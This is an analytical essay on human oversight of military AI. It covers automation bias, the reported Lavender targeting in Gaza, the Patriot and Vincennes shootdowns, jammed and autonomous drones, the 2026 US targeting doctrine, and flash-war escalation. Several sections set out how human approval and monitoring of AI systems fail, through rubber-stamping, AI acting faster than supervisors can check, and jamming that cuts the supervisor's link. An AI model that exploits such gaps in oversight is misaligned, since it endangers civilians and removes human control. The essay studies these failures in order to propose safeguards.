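They describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Other recent work, including a study of cadets by Paul Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, has mainly asked military people for their views. It found that some trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how armies should use and oversee it. Such answers do not show how the same people would act if they had ten seconds to respond to a high-confidence recommendation from an AI.

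### Rejecting good advice

An officer can also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, by rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

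In the West Point study, cadets were counted as rejecting correct AI advice in 44.4% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI's advice differed from the person's first answer. That restriction should have left about half of the cadets' roughly 520 easier rounds with AI advice, but the analysis includes 516. Many of the "rejections" may therefore have come from cadets whose first answer was right and who kept it after the AI gave the same answer. Kahn and colleagues also warn that the measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

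The study is still a reason to measure the two errors separately. An army could easily train officers to be so suspicious of software that they approve fewer bad strikes but also ignore warnings that a target is civilian.

### Lavender as Israeli officers described it

The best-known account of approval without a real decision is *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the Lavender program gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Drawing on journalists' reports, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) explain in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* that the program learns from a small number of confirmed militants and then measures how closely everyone else resembles them. Staff set a threshold, and anyone who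 scores above it becomes a potential target.

Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's score, as could often changing phones or addresses. Abraham's sources said the program sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. According to the sources, the army then approved sweeping use of the list. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. If 10% of them were marked wrongly, that would be about 3,700 people.

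A sample of that size can measure average accuracy fairly well: if 90% of 300 people are correctly identified, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 93%. But the result applies only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. B., a senior officer quoted by Abraham, said that the army lowered the threshold on days when it ran short of targets, which would tend to include more civilians. The sample also could not show whether a marked man still had the phone that the army was tracking.

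B. reported spending 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, mainly to check that the target was a man. B. claimed to have had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The militant groups' armed wings had no women, so the army assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake. The check could catch a phone passed to a militant's wife, but not one passed to his son or brother.

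Two sources said that for each junior militant marked by Lavender, the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians. The army often struck the men at home at night, because they were easier to find there. For a few senior commanders, it reportedly accepted more than 100 civilian deaths.

### The army's denial and the later evidence

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that they did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. They described Lavender as a database, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". They said their directives required analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. The IDF rejected the claim that they had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

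Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army did not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. The army's statement about prediction is hard to reconcile with other evidence. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence commander described a tool that ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants. Three people familiar with the systems told the Post that Lavender scored people this way.

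It is harder to establish what analysts did with the scores. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, and at least eight officers said the amount of checking varied by unit. Some units would confirm that a person was a militant only after hearing them talk about their role in Hamas's armed wing. Three officers said that in other units, being listed in Lavender was enough. The army denied that this was its policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

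The Post reported that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction and cut this to one at the start of the war. One source said that staff sometimes had to confirm only that the target was male. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction.

In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's investigation and conclude that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". They attribute Lavender's use to the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept. The Post's range of three minutes to five hours is evidence against 20 seconds as a general rule. But its sources also described checking that a target was male, which is the check B. said took 20 seconds. Most likely, practice varied between units and over time, and some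 approvals were very brief, though nobody outside the army knows how many.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the army's systems. Human Rights Watch concluded in 2024 that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Soldiers gave further testimony in *Naza*, a documentary that won a prize in Venice in September 2026. Abraham co-directed the film, so it is not a fully independent check on the original report.

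The civilian limits are better established. The Times found that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In earlier wars the limit was often zero, sometimes five, and rarely ten or more. Officers who knew the orders confirmed the wording that The Times reported. The army acknowledged changing its rules of engagement but maintained that its methods were lawful. From November it halved the limit for strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat.

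Officers often judged the civilian risk from a rough estimate. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors, used phone signals to estimate how many residents had left each one, and assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. The estimate could also be hours old. In mid-November 2023, officers approved a strike on a money changer seven hours after they had last checked where he was. The strike killed two women, and he survived because he had left.

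If the officers' accounts are accurate, automation bias explains only part of what happened. The army had measured Lavender's error rate, and Abraham's sources said they had to treat its judgement much like an order. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that senior commanders are at fault when procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. A more sceptical officer in B.'s position would still have had little evidence to examine and been under pressure to approve.

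### Measuring whether approval is real

An army can use refusals to test whether its officers are exercising judgement. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and the approving officer refuses 5. Even if every refusal is correct, the officer catches only 5% of the errors and approves 95 wrong targets, so the share of wrong targets falls only from 10% to 9.5% (95 of 995). If the 5 refused targets are valid, the officer catches no errors.

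An officer who refuses *R* targets from a list containing *E* errors can have caught at most a fraction *R*/*E* of the errors, and may have caught far fewer. Someone who refused 100 of the 1,000 at random would catch about 10 errors and reject about 90 valid targets. A high refusal rate therefore does not prove good judgement, but a refusal rate far below the error rate shows that most errors are getting through.

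The army has to know the error rate to make this comparison. It can have a separate team investigate a random sample of recommendations from scratch, much as Israeli staff reportedly did with Lavender. That check reportedly led the Israeli army to reduce supervision, but the army could equally have used the finding of 10% errors to judge the officers who approved targets. An officer who refused far fewer than one target in ten would have been missing most of the mistakes.

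The army can measure directly how often an officer catches errors by planting some and counting the share caught, as with the earlier checks on a target. It should also investigate some of the real targets the officer refused, to find out how often the refusals were mistaken.

Time per decision is easy to record, but the average can mislead. An officer who approves 900 targets in 10 seconds each and spends half an hour on each of the other 100 has an average of just over three minutes. The army should look at the shortest times and compare them with how long the evidence takes to read. If a folder takes two minutes to read, an approval after 20 seconds shows that the officer did not read it, but a longer time does not prove that the officer did.

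### Training and displays

Training takes no time during an attack. The West Point results are encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues did not assign some cadets to training and others to none, so the results cannot show that training works. Horowitz and Kahn's survey is a reason to be careful with short courses, because people who knew a little about AI accepted its advice more often than people who knew almost nothing. A useful course would probably have to let officers see the software fail.

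Displays that show uncertainty add a few seconds at most. The cadets' response to the description of the adviser suggests that trained users can take such information into account. However, the description covered the adviser's testing in general, not the reliability of a particular answer, so the experiment does not show whether officers would treat a truck marked "70%" differently from one marked "95%". Lavender already produced scores, but by the officers' accounts, the army used them to decide how many people to mark and did not require staff to look harder at the doubtful cases.

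Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with a recommendation and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An army should therefore prefer a screen that makes the officer open the latest image over one that only explains the score.

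Better software will not remove the problem. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. B. similarly said that staff checked Lavender's targets at first but stopped once it was right most of the time. Planted errors might help keep officers alert by making mistakes more common, but they could also lead officers to reject good advice.

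### Judging first and limiting volume

An officer could be required to record a judgement before seeing the machine's, which makes it harder to adopt the machine's answer without thinking. Participants in both aircraft experiments recorded their own answer first in every round, and some still switched to wrong answers. Since no participant saw the AI's advice first, the experiments cannot show how much the order helps.

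Judging a target before seeing the software's recommendation is slow, because the officer has to do much of the work the software was meant to save. An army could require it for a random tenth of targets. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the officer would judge about 100 targets unaided, including about 10 of the wrong ones. The army could then investigate the cases where the officer and the software disagreed, with a tenth of the work of judging every target this way.

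Limits on volume slow the process the most. The experiments did not test them, but the reporting from Gaza shows why they may be necessary. Checking 37,000 people takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 18,500 hours at half an hour each. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed Israel's target centre around the clock early in the war. If 100 of them had been on duty at any time and done nothing else, they could have given everyone on the list half an hour in under eight days. They had other work, and half an hour might not have been enough, but the army did not obviously lack the staff for checks much longer than 20 seconds.

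Israel set a related limit on 8 October 2023, when an order allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger a total of up to 500 civilians a day. Military officials called it a precaution, though the legal scholar Michael Schmitt told the Times that officers might have read it as a quota. The army removed the limit two days later.

Commanders may also find it hard to keep to a limit when political leaders want more strikes. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), a commentary strongly critical of the war, recounts a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. Told that the air force had hit 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked why it had not hit 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Ben Daniel argues that approving strikes one at a time reveals little about the total harm when software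 can supply thousands of targets. Of these remedies, only a limit on volume addresses this objection, because a campaign could kill a very large number of civilians even if each strike passed a careful review.

### When delay costs lives

Commanders have a serious argument against slower approval, because a rocket crew that escapes during a ten-minute review may kill people that evening. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Post that the faster Israel destroys enemy capabilities, the shorter a war will be and the fewer casualties it will cause. The IDF told the Post its tools had, if anything, reduced civilian harm and made the process more accurate. B. had more trust in a statistical system than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

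Delaying an attack to check targets can do more harm than good. Suppose software recommends 100 targets, 10 of them wrong, and each attack on a wrong target kills four civilians. A slower check that catches half the errors saves 20 lives, but it also gives the 90 valid targets time to escape or attack. Leaving aside civilians near the valid targets, the check increases total deaths if the delay leads to more than 20 extra deaths, or about one for every four or five valid targets.

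Delay could plausibly do that much harm when the targets are rocket launchers about to fire. It is much less likely to do so when the targets are junior militants asleep at home, whom the army could find again the next night. Yet one of Abraham's sources defended quick approval for junior militants, saying they were not worth an officer's time. An army that wanted to save lives would keep its fastest approvals for targets that pose an immediate threat.

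The claim that speed shortens wars is harder to test. Ben Daniel notes that Israel reported striking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. The war was still going on 14 months after it began. It might have lasted even longer with slower targeting, but the fast early strikes did not end it quickly.

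## Supervising weapons that act too fast for approval

A ten-minute review may give a rocket crew time to escape, and an incoming missile leaves even less time, since it can hit a ship before an officer finishes reading one screen. Some defensive weapons therefore have a human on the loop, who can stop them but does not approve each shot. How much that person can do depends mainly on how many seconds an attack leaves.

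### The time budget

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 25 km away. The missile will arrive in 83 seconds at 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, or in 29 seconds at 850 metres a second. If the ship needs about 15 seconds to track the missile and get an interceptor to it, people have about 68 seconds to act in the first case and 14 in the second. A missile that flies low may stay below the horizon until it is much closer, so the table also shows detection at 10 km.

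| Distance at detection | Missile speed | Time to impact | Left for people | Left per missile if four arrive together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km | 300 m/s | 83 s | 68 s | 17 s |
| 25 km | 850 m/s | 29 s | 14 s | Under 4 s |
| 10 km | 300 m/s | 33 s | 18 s | Under 5 s |
| 10 km | 850 m/s | 12 s | None | None |

The last column is based on one officer considering the missiles one at a time, although the weapon can deal with all four at once. A trained officer with 68 seconds can examine a radar track, ask a colleague about it and decide, but one with 14 seconds can do little more than react to an alarm.

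To give its officers 20 seconds against the faster missile, a navy needs to detect it 35 seconds before impact, at about 30 km. A better radar, or a second ship further out, may therefore do more for human control than extra training.

The choice between approval and supervision matters most when the officer hesitates, because a weapon that needs approval will not fire and one that is only supervised will. Holding fire may let an incoming missile sink the ship, and firing may hit an airliner.

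### What a supervisor can still do

Most of a supervisor's influence comes before the attack. The crew can confine automatic fire to certain directions, speeds and heights, in line with their rules of engagement, and commanders can route friendly aircraft elsewhere. The crew can also keep the weapon in manual mode until they have some warning of an attack, but they may then react too slowly to a missile that arrives without warning.

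Supervision helps if the supervisor has information the weapon lacks, such as an airline's flight plan or a radio call from a damaged allied aircraft. As with approval, the supervisor needs more than the weapon's own display.

A supervisor can stop the weapon only before launch, unless the crew can destroy the interceptor in flight. Against the faster missile, that leaves 14 seconds. If the supervisor takes 5 seconds to notice a problem, 5 to understand it and 3 to press the button, 13 of those seconds are gone.

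### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system uses radar-guided missiles to defend troops and bases. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, none of which did any damage. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) counted 11 engagements by US units in all, so 18% hit friendly aircraft.

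In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's display marked it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an automatic "friend or foe" query and got no reply. They fired, and both airmen died. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found several contributing causes:

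- **Classification.** The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, not just the known Iraqi threat. They were so broad that an aircraft coming in to land could match them.
- **Identification.** The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that gave the crew no warning. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a simpler identification mode that all coalition aircraft used.
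- **Communications.** The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about other aircraft in the area.
- **Rules and training.** The rules of engagement did not prevent the crew from firing in self-defence on a misclassified friendly aircraft. Instructors had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

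The crew followed their rules. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, reports that Central Command's own investigation found no negligence.

The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. It estimated that they had about one minute to decide, but Hawley gives less than ten seconds. The two may have measured different intervals. With a minute, the crew could have tried to reach headquarters, whereas ten seconds would have left them little choice but to trust the display.

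In the second shootdown, a Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. Less is public about this case. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, published only a summary of its Patriot review. The summary described the system's operating protocol as "largely automatic". A person still launched the missile at the Tornado, but software had classified the target, and the crew had not been trained to spot false alarms.

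The board thought this way of operating suited heavy missile attacks but not the skies over Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile engaged. If the software wrongly labelled 1 friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about 4 false alarms alongside the 9 real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. A crew that trusted every alarm would eventually shoot down a friendly aircraft.

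#### What changed afterwards

The British recommended that every aircraft check its transponder with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn the crew of any transponder failure. The Defense Science Board called for safe return corridors for aircraft and more operator control over each Patriot battery. The US Army rewrote much of the software and tried moving the decision to fire from two people in a van to a larger coordination centre with a wider view of the airspace.

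Hawley's team watched a trial of the new software and found that friendly-fire incidents, and the conditions that lead to them, were "still all-too-frequent". The crews had completed their scheduled training without reaching the required standard. Trials before the war had also shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training had not covered it. Hawley traced the shootdowns less to the operators than to decisions like this, which designers, trainers and commanders had made over many years. As designers automated more of Patriot, the crew's job changed from operating a weapon to supervising one, but the army kept training crews in routine drills.

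### The USS Vincennes in 1988

The Patriot crew believed an incorrect display, whereas officers on the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, acted on a report that contradicted accurate data. The main official account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. It shows that the ship's Aegis system tracked the airliner's height and speed correctly but could not identify types of aircraft, so people had to do that. The West Point study of automation bias is therefore wrong to say that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian.

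On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. An operator picked up a military identification code and announced an F-14 fighter. The code may have come from another aircraft, because he had left his equipment pointed at the airport area and it did not follow moving targets automatically. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings and kept approaching.

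As the airliner approached, a petty officer repeatedly reported that it was descending and speeding up, as an attacker might, although his own display showed it climbing steadily. The officer in charge of air defence passed the report to the captain, Will Rogers, without checking his own console, which would have shown the error at once. Medical experts called in by the investigators suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that a person under stress who expects an attack misperceives evidence that does not fit.

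The crew detected the aircraft seven minutes and five seconds before the decision to fire, but Rogers had less than one minute to decide. He had already declined to fire at 20 miles because he lacked electronic evidence that the aircraft was a fighter. Most of his attention was on the gunboats. His large screens could not show the aircraft's altitude as it changed, so he depended on what people told him.

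Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought the last warning of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since the aircraft was still close, unidentified and silent. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* notes that Crowe's first public account had wrongly described the aircraft as diving.

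The Pentagon admitted error in downing an Iranian jet but cleared the ship's captain and crew, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The armed forces were judging their own officers, and the investigators had no access to Iranian evidence such as the flight recorder. Their finding about the jet's altitude is still convincing because it is based on the ship's recordings and counts against the crew.

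The case shows that having a human in the loop does not guarantee the right decision, even with accurate sensors and several minutes' warning. A machine would not necessarily have done better. A weapon set to fire at any unidentified aircraft that came close and ignored warnings would also have hit the airliner. If the weapon had also required the target to be descending, it might not have fired.

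Crowe recommended showing on the main screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. This would have taken no extra time during the attack and would have let several people check the report. Telling crews to trust their instruments might have helped on the Vincennes, but it would have made the Patriot crew's mistake more likely. A crew needs a quick way to compare the machine's classification with the raw measurements and an outside source.

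### When jamming cuts the link

A drone's supervisor may be many kilometres away from it, whereas a ship's crew is close to its gun. An enemy can jam the drone's radio link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies, which cuts off the supervisor's video and stops commands from reaching the drone. Someone must therefore decide before launch whether the drone will continue alone or abort if it loses the link.

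If a weapon aborts when it loses contact with its supervisor, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer, but if it continues, the jammer removes human supervision. For example, an army might launch 100 drones that would each find a target, and lose contact with 70 of them. The army can make 30 attacks if the 70 abort, or 100 if they continue. If supervisors with working links would have stopped 1 attack in 20 because civilians were present, about 3 or 4 of the 70 unsupervised attacks would hit civilians whom a supervisor would have spared.

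The right choice depends heavily on what a person decided before the link failed. If the drone unit's officer has picked out an army truck and the link fails four seconds before impact, the drone carries out a decision the officer made using recent information. If the link fails twenty minutes before the drone finds any truck, no person has judged the target. The unit could let a drone continue only against a target that an officer had already chosen, and only for a few seconds. Otherwise the drone would fly back or disarm itself. It should not just drop, since it might land on a house while its explosive is still live.

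Such a ban may not last under pressure. If an army's drones can already select targets by themselves, the army can lift the ban as soon as jamming makes them ineffective.

Jamming also makes it harder to establish afterwards what a drone did. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that nobody can verify what a jammed drone detected or targeted, so its operators can be judged only by the instructions given before launch. A drone could record its sensor readings, but one that explodes on its target will probably destroy the recording.

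### Autonomous drone attacks in Ukraine

Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes two attacks in Ukraine in which drones reportedly killed people without human control. In one of them, in 2024, ten drones dived into a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people killed by autonomous drones. The drones' maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that AI identified the targets and that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area.

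This account comes from someone with a commercial interest in showing that the drones work. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), a post on a software company's blog, describes what may be the same event, near the neighbouring town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. A swarm reportedly cut its communications before selecting and striking targets. Wondrasek calls the report unconfirmed and notes that Ukraine denies fielding such systems. If Ukraine means only that they are not in regular service, a single test could still have taken place. The attack is plausible because the necessary technology existed, but the public evidence for it is mostly testimony from those involved.

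The second attack is better established. In July 2026, a Russian drone shaped like a model aeroplane killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, forensic analysis found that it had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building on the way and exploded near sheltering civilians.

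The analysis is good evidence that nobody was controlling the drone when it crashed, but not that it chose to attack people. According to the analysis, it hit them by accident while heading for something else. The drone may have been looking for propane tanks in general, or flying to particular ones that a person had selected. Only the first would clearly make it autonomous under the American definition.

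The distinction affects the remedy. Better target recognition would not have prevented a collision with a building, but a higher approach or a ban on flights over inhabited streets might have. A supervisor with a working link might also have steered the drone away, if the video was clear and the delay short.

As after the Minab strike, prosecutors would struggle to prove the intent needed for a war crimes conviction. Castellanos-Jankiewicz therefore wants a treaty that makes states answerable for fielding unpredictable weapons and companies liable for building them. The Zaporizhzhia case supports part of this argument, since the mistake may have been in the navigation software. But the operators also sent an experimental weapon carrying explosives into a city, and people could have judged that risk before launch.

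### The American targeting doctrine of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, as Bloomberg reported in June from internal documents (summarised in Amoussou, *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, 2026). Wondrasek quotes the doctrine as including "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to a summary by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), the doctrine presents such systems as a possible future change and states that people initiate actions under current rules.

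The Pentagon has not released the new text, so outsiders know the passage only from press reports. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) does confirm that the doctrine changed. Its list of 1 May releases includes a targeting publication updated to match the joint one, with 50 revised definitions and new requirements on reducing civilian harm. The short description of that publication does not mention AI.

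As reported, "actions" could mean anything from AI redirecting a surveillance drone by itself to AI launching a missile. A doctrine also does not authorise any particular weapon, so an autonomous weapon would still need whatever testing and approval Directive 3000.09 requires. That directive already allowed weapons with no human in the loop. The passage may therefore matter more as a sign of what commanders should prepare for than as a new permission.

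#### The case for letting AI start actions

According to Sputnik, the doctrine's main argument is that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI may require fully autonomous systems. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman told Schogol, a reporter for the military news site Task & Purpose, that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were trying to replace humans with AI. He gave the example of a weapon that detects movement and fires automatically. If such weapons work, an army that waits for its officers' approval could lose before they respond.

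The short time available to respond supports this argument in the case of missile defence, and jamming supports it in the case of some drones. The doctrine also reportedly includes warnings about moral and legal dilemmas and about relying on AI without human oversight. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the changes came from a comprehensive review over several years.

#### The case against

Speed is a much weaker reason to let AI start attacks on buildings or other targets that planners choose in advance. Early in the war against Iran, US forces struck about 1,000 targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds. Ten officers sharing these decisions around the clock could have spent more than 14 minutes on each. That may not be enough time for a thorough check, but it is enough for a person to decide whether to attack.

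Monitoring can also fail when software acts faster than people can follow. A supervisor who needs 10 seconds to check an action can check 6 a minute. If AI starts 30 actions a minute, 24 go ahead unchecked, even if the supervisor never tires or shows automation bias. Critics raised a similar concern at a Washington hearing in September, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

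These weapons can endanger friendly troops as well as civilians. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if it changed its directive to field weapons faster, shorten testing or reduce human judgement (Gallego (2026)). The Patriot shootdowns give good reason for his question. If both sides let software start attacks, their systems could also react to each other before either side's supervisors understood what was happening.

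#### Where to draw the line

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the Pentagon's National Defense University, proposes giving AI more freedom to combine and classify intelligence, while requiring immediate human approval to designate or engage a target. This would stop an AI system from attacking a target it had misidentified. Without exceptions, however, the approval requirement would prevent a ship's gun from firing in time at the fastest missiles. France also maintains that a human must remain involved in the decision, according to Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026).

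A narrower rule could let AI start an attack only when waiting for approval would probably lead to deaths, the target is an incoming weapon, and the crew can keep friendly and civilian aircraft out of the area. It would allow automatic fire at a missile over open sea but not a strike on a warehouse. The Patriot battery in Kuwait would not have met the last condition, because friendly aircraft were returning to a nearby base.

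The Pentagon has not said publicly which actions it would let AI take without prior human approval. Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to ABC17 News, which also notes that the law does not explicitly limit where commanders may use AI. His statement described current practice, which would reportedly change under the doctrine. The House version of the annual defence bill would require guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Such guidelines could at least specify which actions AI may start and how many of them one person may supervise at a time.

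## Preventing an AI error from starting or widening a war

Checks on weapons, targets and operators can prevent many wrongful attacks, but not all. If one happens, or if a computer falsely reports an attack, leaders may have only minutes to keep the response from growing into a war.

### Four routes from error to war

A warning system can report an attack that is not happening, and leaders may then retaliate against a country that has not attacked. The danger is greatest with nuclear weapons. A missile from another continent arrives in about half an hour, and leaders may fear that if they wait, it will destroy the weapons they would need to respond.

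A real but unintended attack can also look as if it was ordered. Suppose the drone unit destroys a neighbouring army's truck by mistake, and that army shells the unit's base in reply. The unit's government knows it didn't order an attack, so it sees the shelling as unprovoked. Each government believes the other started the fighting.

Two automated forces could also react to each other before anyone in charge understands what is happening. For example, one side might mistakenly send 10 drones across the border, and software on both sides might answer every attack within five seconds. If each reply is 20% larger than the attack before it, a single reply grows to about 90 drones after one minute and 800 after two. Leaders who get their first report after ten minutes would be too late to stop the escalation. If each reply is instead 20% smaller, the exchange dies out after about 50 drones in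 all.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of "flash wars". The name recalls the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs helped drive American share prices down and back up within about half an hour. Nobody has the authority to halt two armies the way a stock exchange can suspend trading. According to CNAS (2021), Chinese scholars call the point at which combat outruns human control a battlefield "singularity", while some Americans call it "hyperwar". CNAS warns that people could lose control of escalation and find it harder to end the war. No two automated forces have yet fought each other in this way, so the evidence for this risk is mostly theory and games.

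A government that risks only machines may start fights it would otherwise avoid. But losing a machine also creates less pressure for revenge than losing people. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Uncrewed weapons could therefore make small attacks more common but each one less likely to lead to war, and it is unclear which effect would be larger.

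### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The software, which was automated but not AI in the modern sense, assigned the warning its highest reliability rating. Relations were very tense because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

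The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors what the alarm meant. He reported a malfunction. He later said he was far from certain, but he thought a real American attack would begin with hundreds of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar operators saw nothing. Soviet investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

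Petrov had no power to launch missiles, so he may not have prevented a nuclear war, as is often said. Senior officers and political leaders would have had to believe his report and order an attack, and they might have waited for radar to confirm it. He certainly removed a dangerous step, because nobody had to decide whether to launch in response to an apparently confirmed attack.

### How far to believe an alarm

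Petrov's doubts were also statistically sound. Suppose a warning system detects every real attack and gives one false alarm a year, and the yearly chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000. Over 1,000 years, the system would give about 1,000 false alarms and one real alarm. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 1), or about 0.1%.

A second sensor of a different type, such as a radar, helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. If it also gives one false alarm a year, and officers act only when both alarms sound within ten minutes of each other, the false alarms coincide about once in 26,000 years. A double alarm would then be real about 96% of the time.

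The table compares this with two other cases.

| Warning system | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 a year | 0.1% |
| One much better sensor | 1 a century | 9% |
| Two independent sensors | 1 in 26,000 years | 96% |
| Two sensors that share 1 in 100 of their false alarms | About 1 a century | 9% |

The much better sensor could be more dangerous. Ten out of eleven of its alarms are still false, but most officers would serve their whole careers without seeing a false alarm and would probably believe the first alarm they saw. An army that uses AI to filter out false alarms therefore needs to train its officers to doubt the alarms that remain.

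The last row is another common-cause failure. On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack meant for training appeared at the same time on live screens in several American command centres, because the screens shared a source. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no attack. If an AI program merges satellite and radar data before anyone sees either, officers can no longer check each source separately.

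The calculation depends heavily on the chance of a real attack, which nobody knows. During a crisis, leaders might put the chance of an attack in the coming week at 1 in 100. If the sensor still gives one false alarm a year, an alarm that week would have about a 34% chance of being real, which makes it much harder to dismiss.

Waiting for a second sensor also has drawbacks. If each sensor misses 5% of real attacks, a rule that requires both will miss nearly 10%. Radar also detects a missile later than a satellite does, so leaders have less time to decide. A country whose weapons can survive a first strike, such as those on submarines, can wait without losing its ability to retaliate. Having such weapons may do more to prevent an accidental war than any improvement in the warning software.

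### A wargame with autonomous weapons

RAND, an American research organisation, explored the other routes in a wargame for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. People played China, the United States, Japan and South Korea in a future East Asia where all sides had many autonomous systems. An article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, recounts the moves:

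- The United States and Japan held exercises near disputed islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watched.
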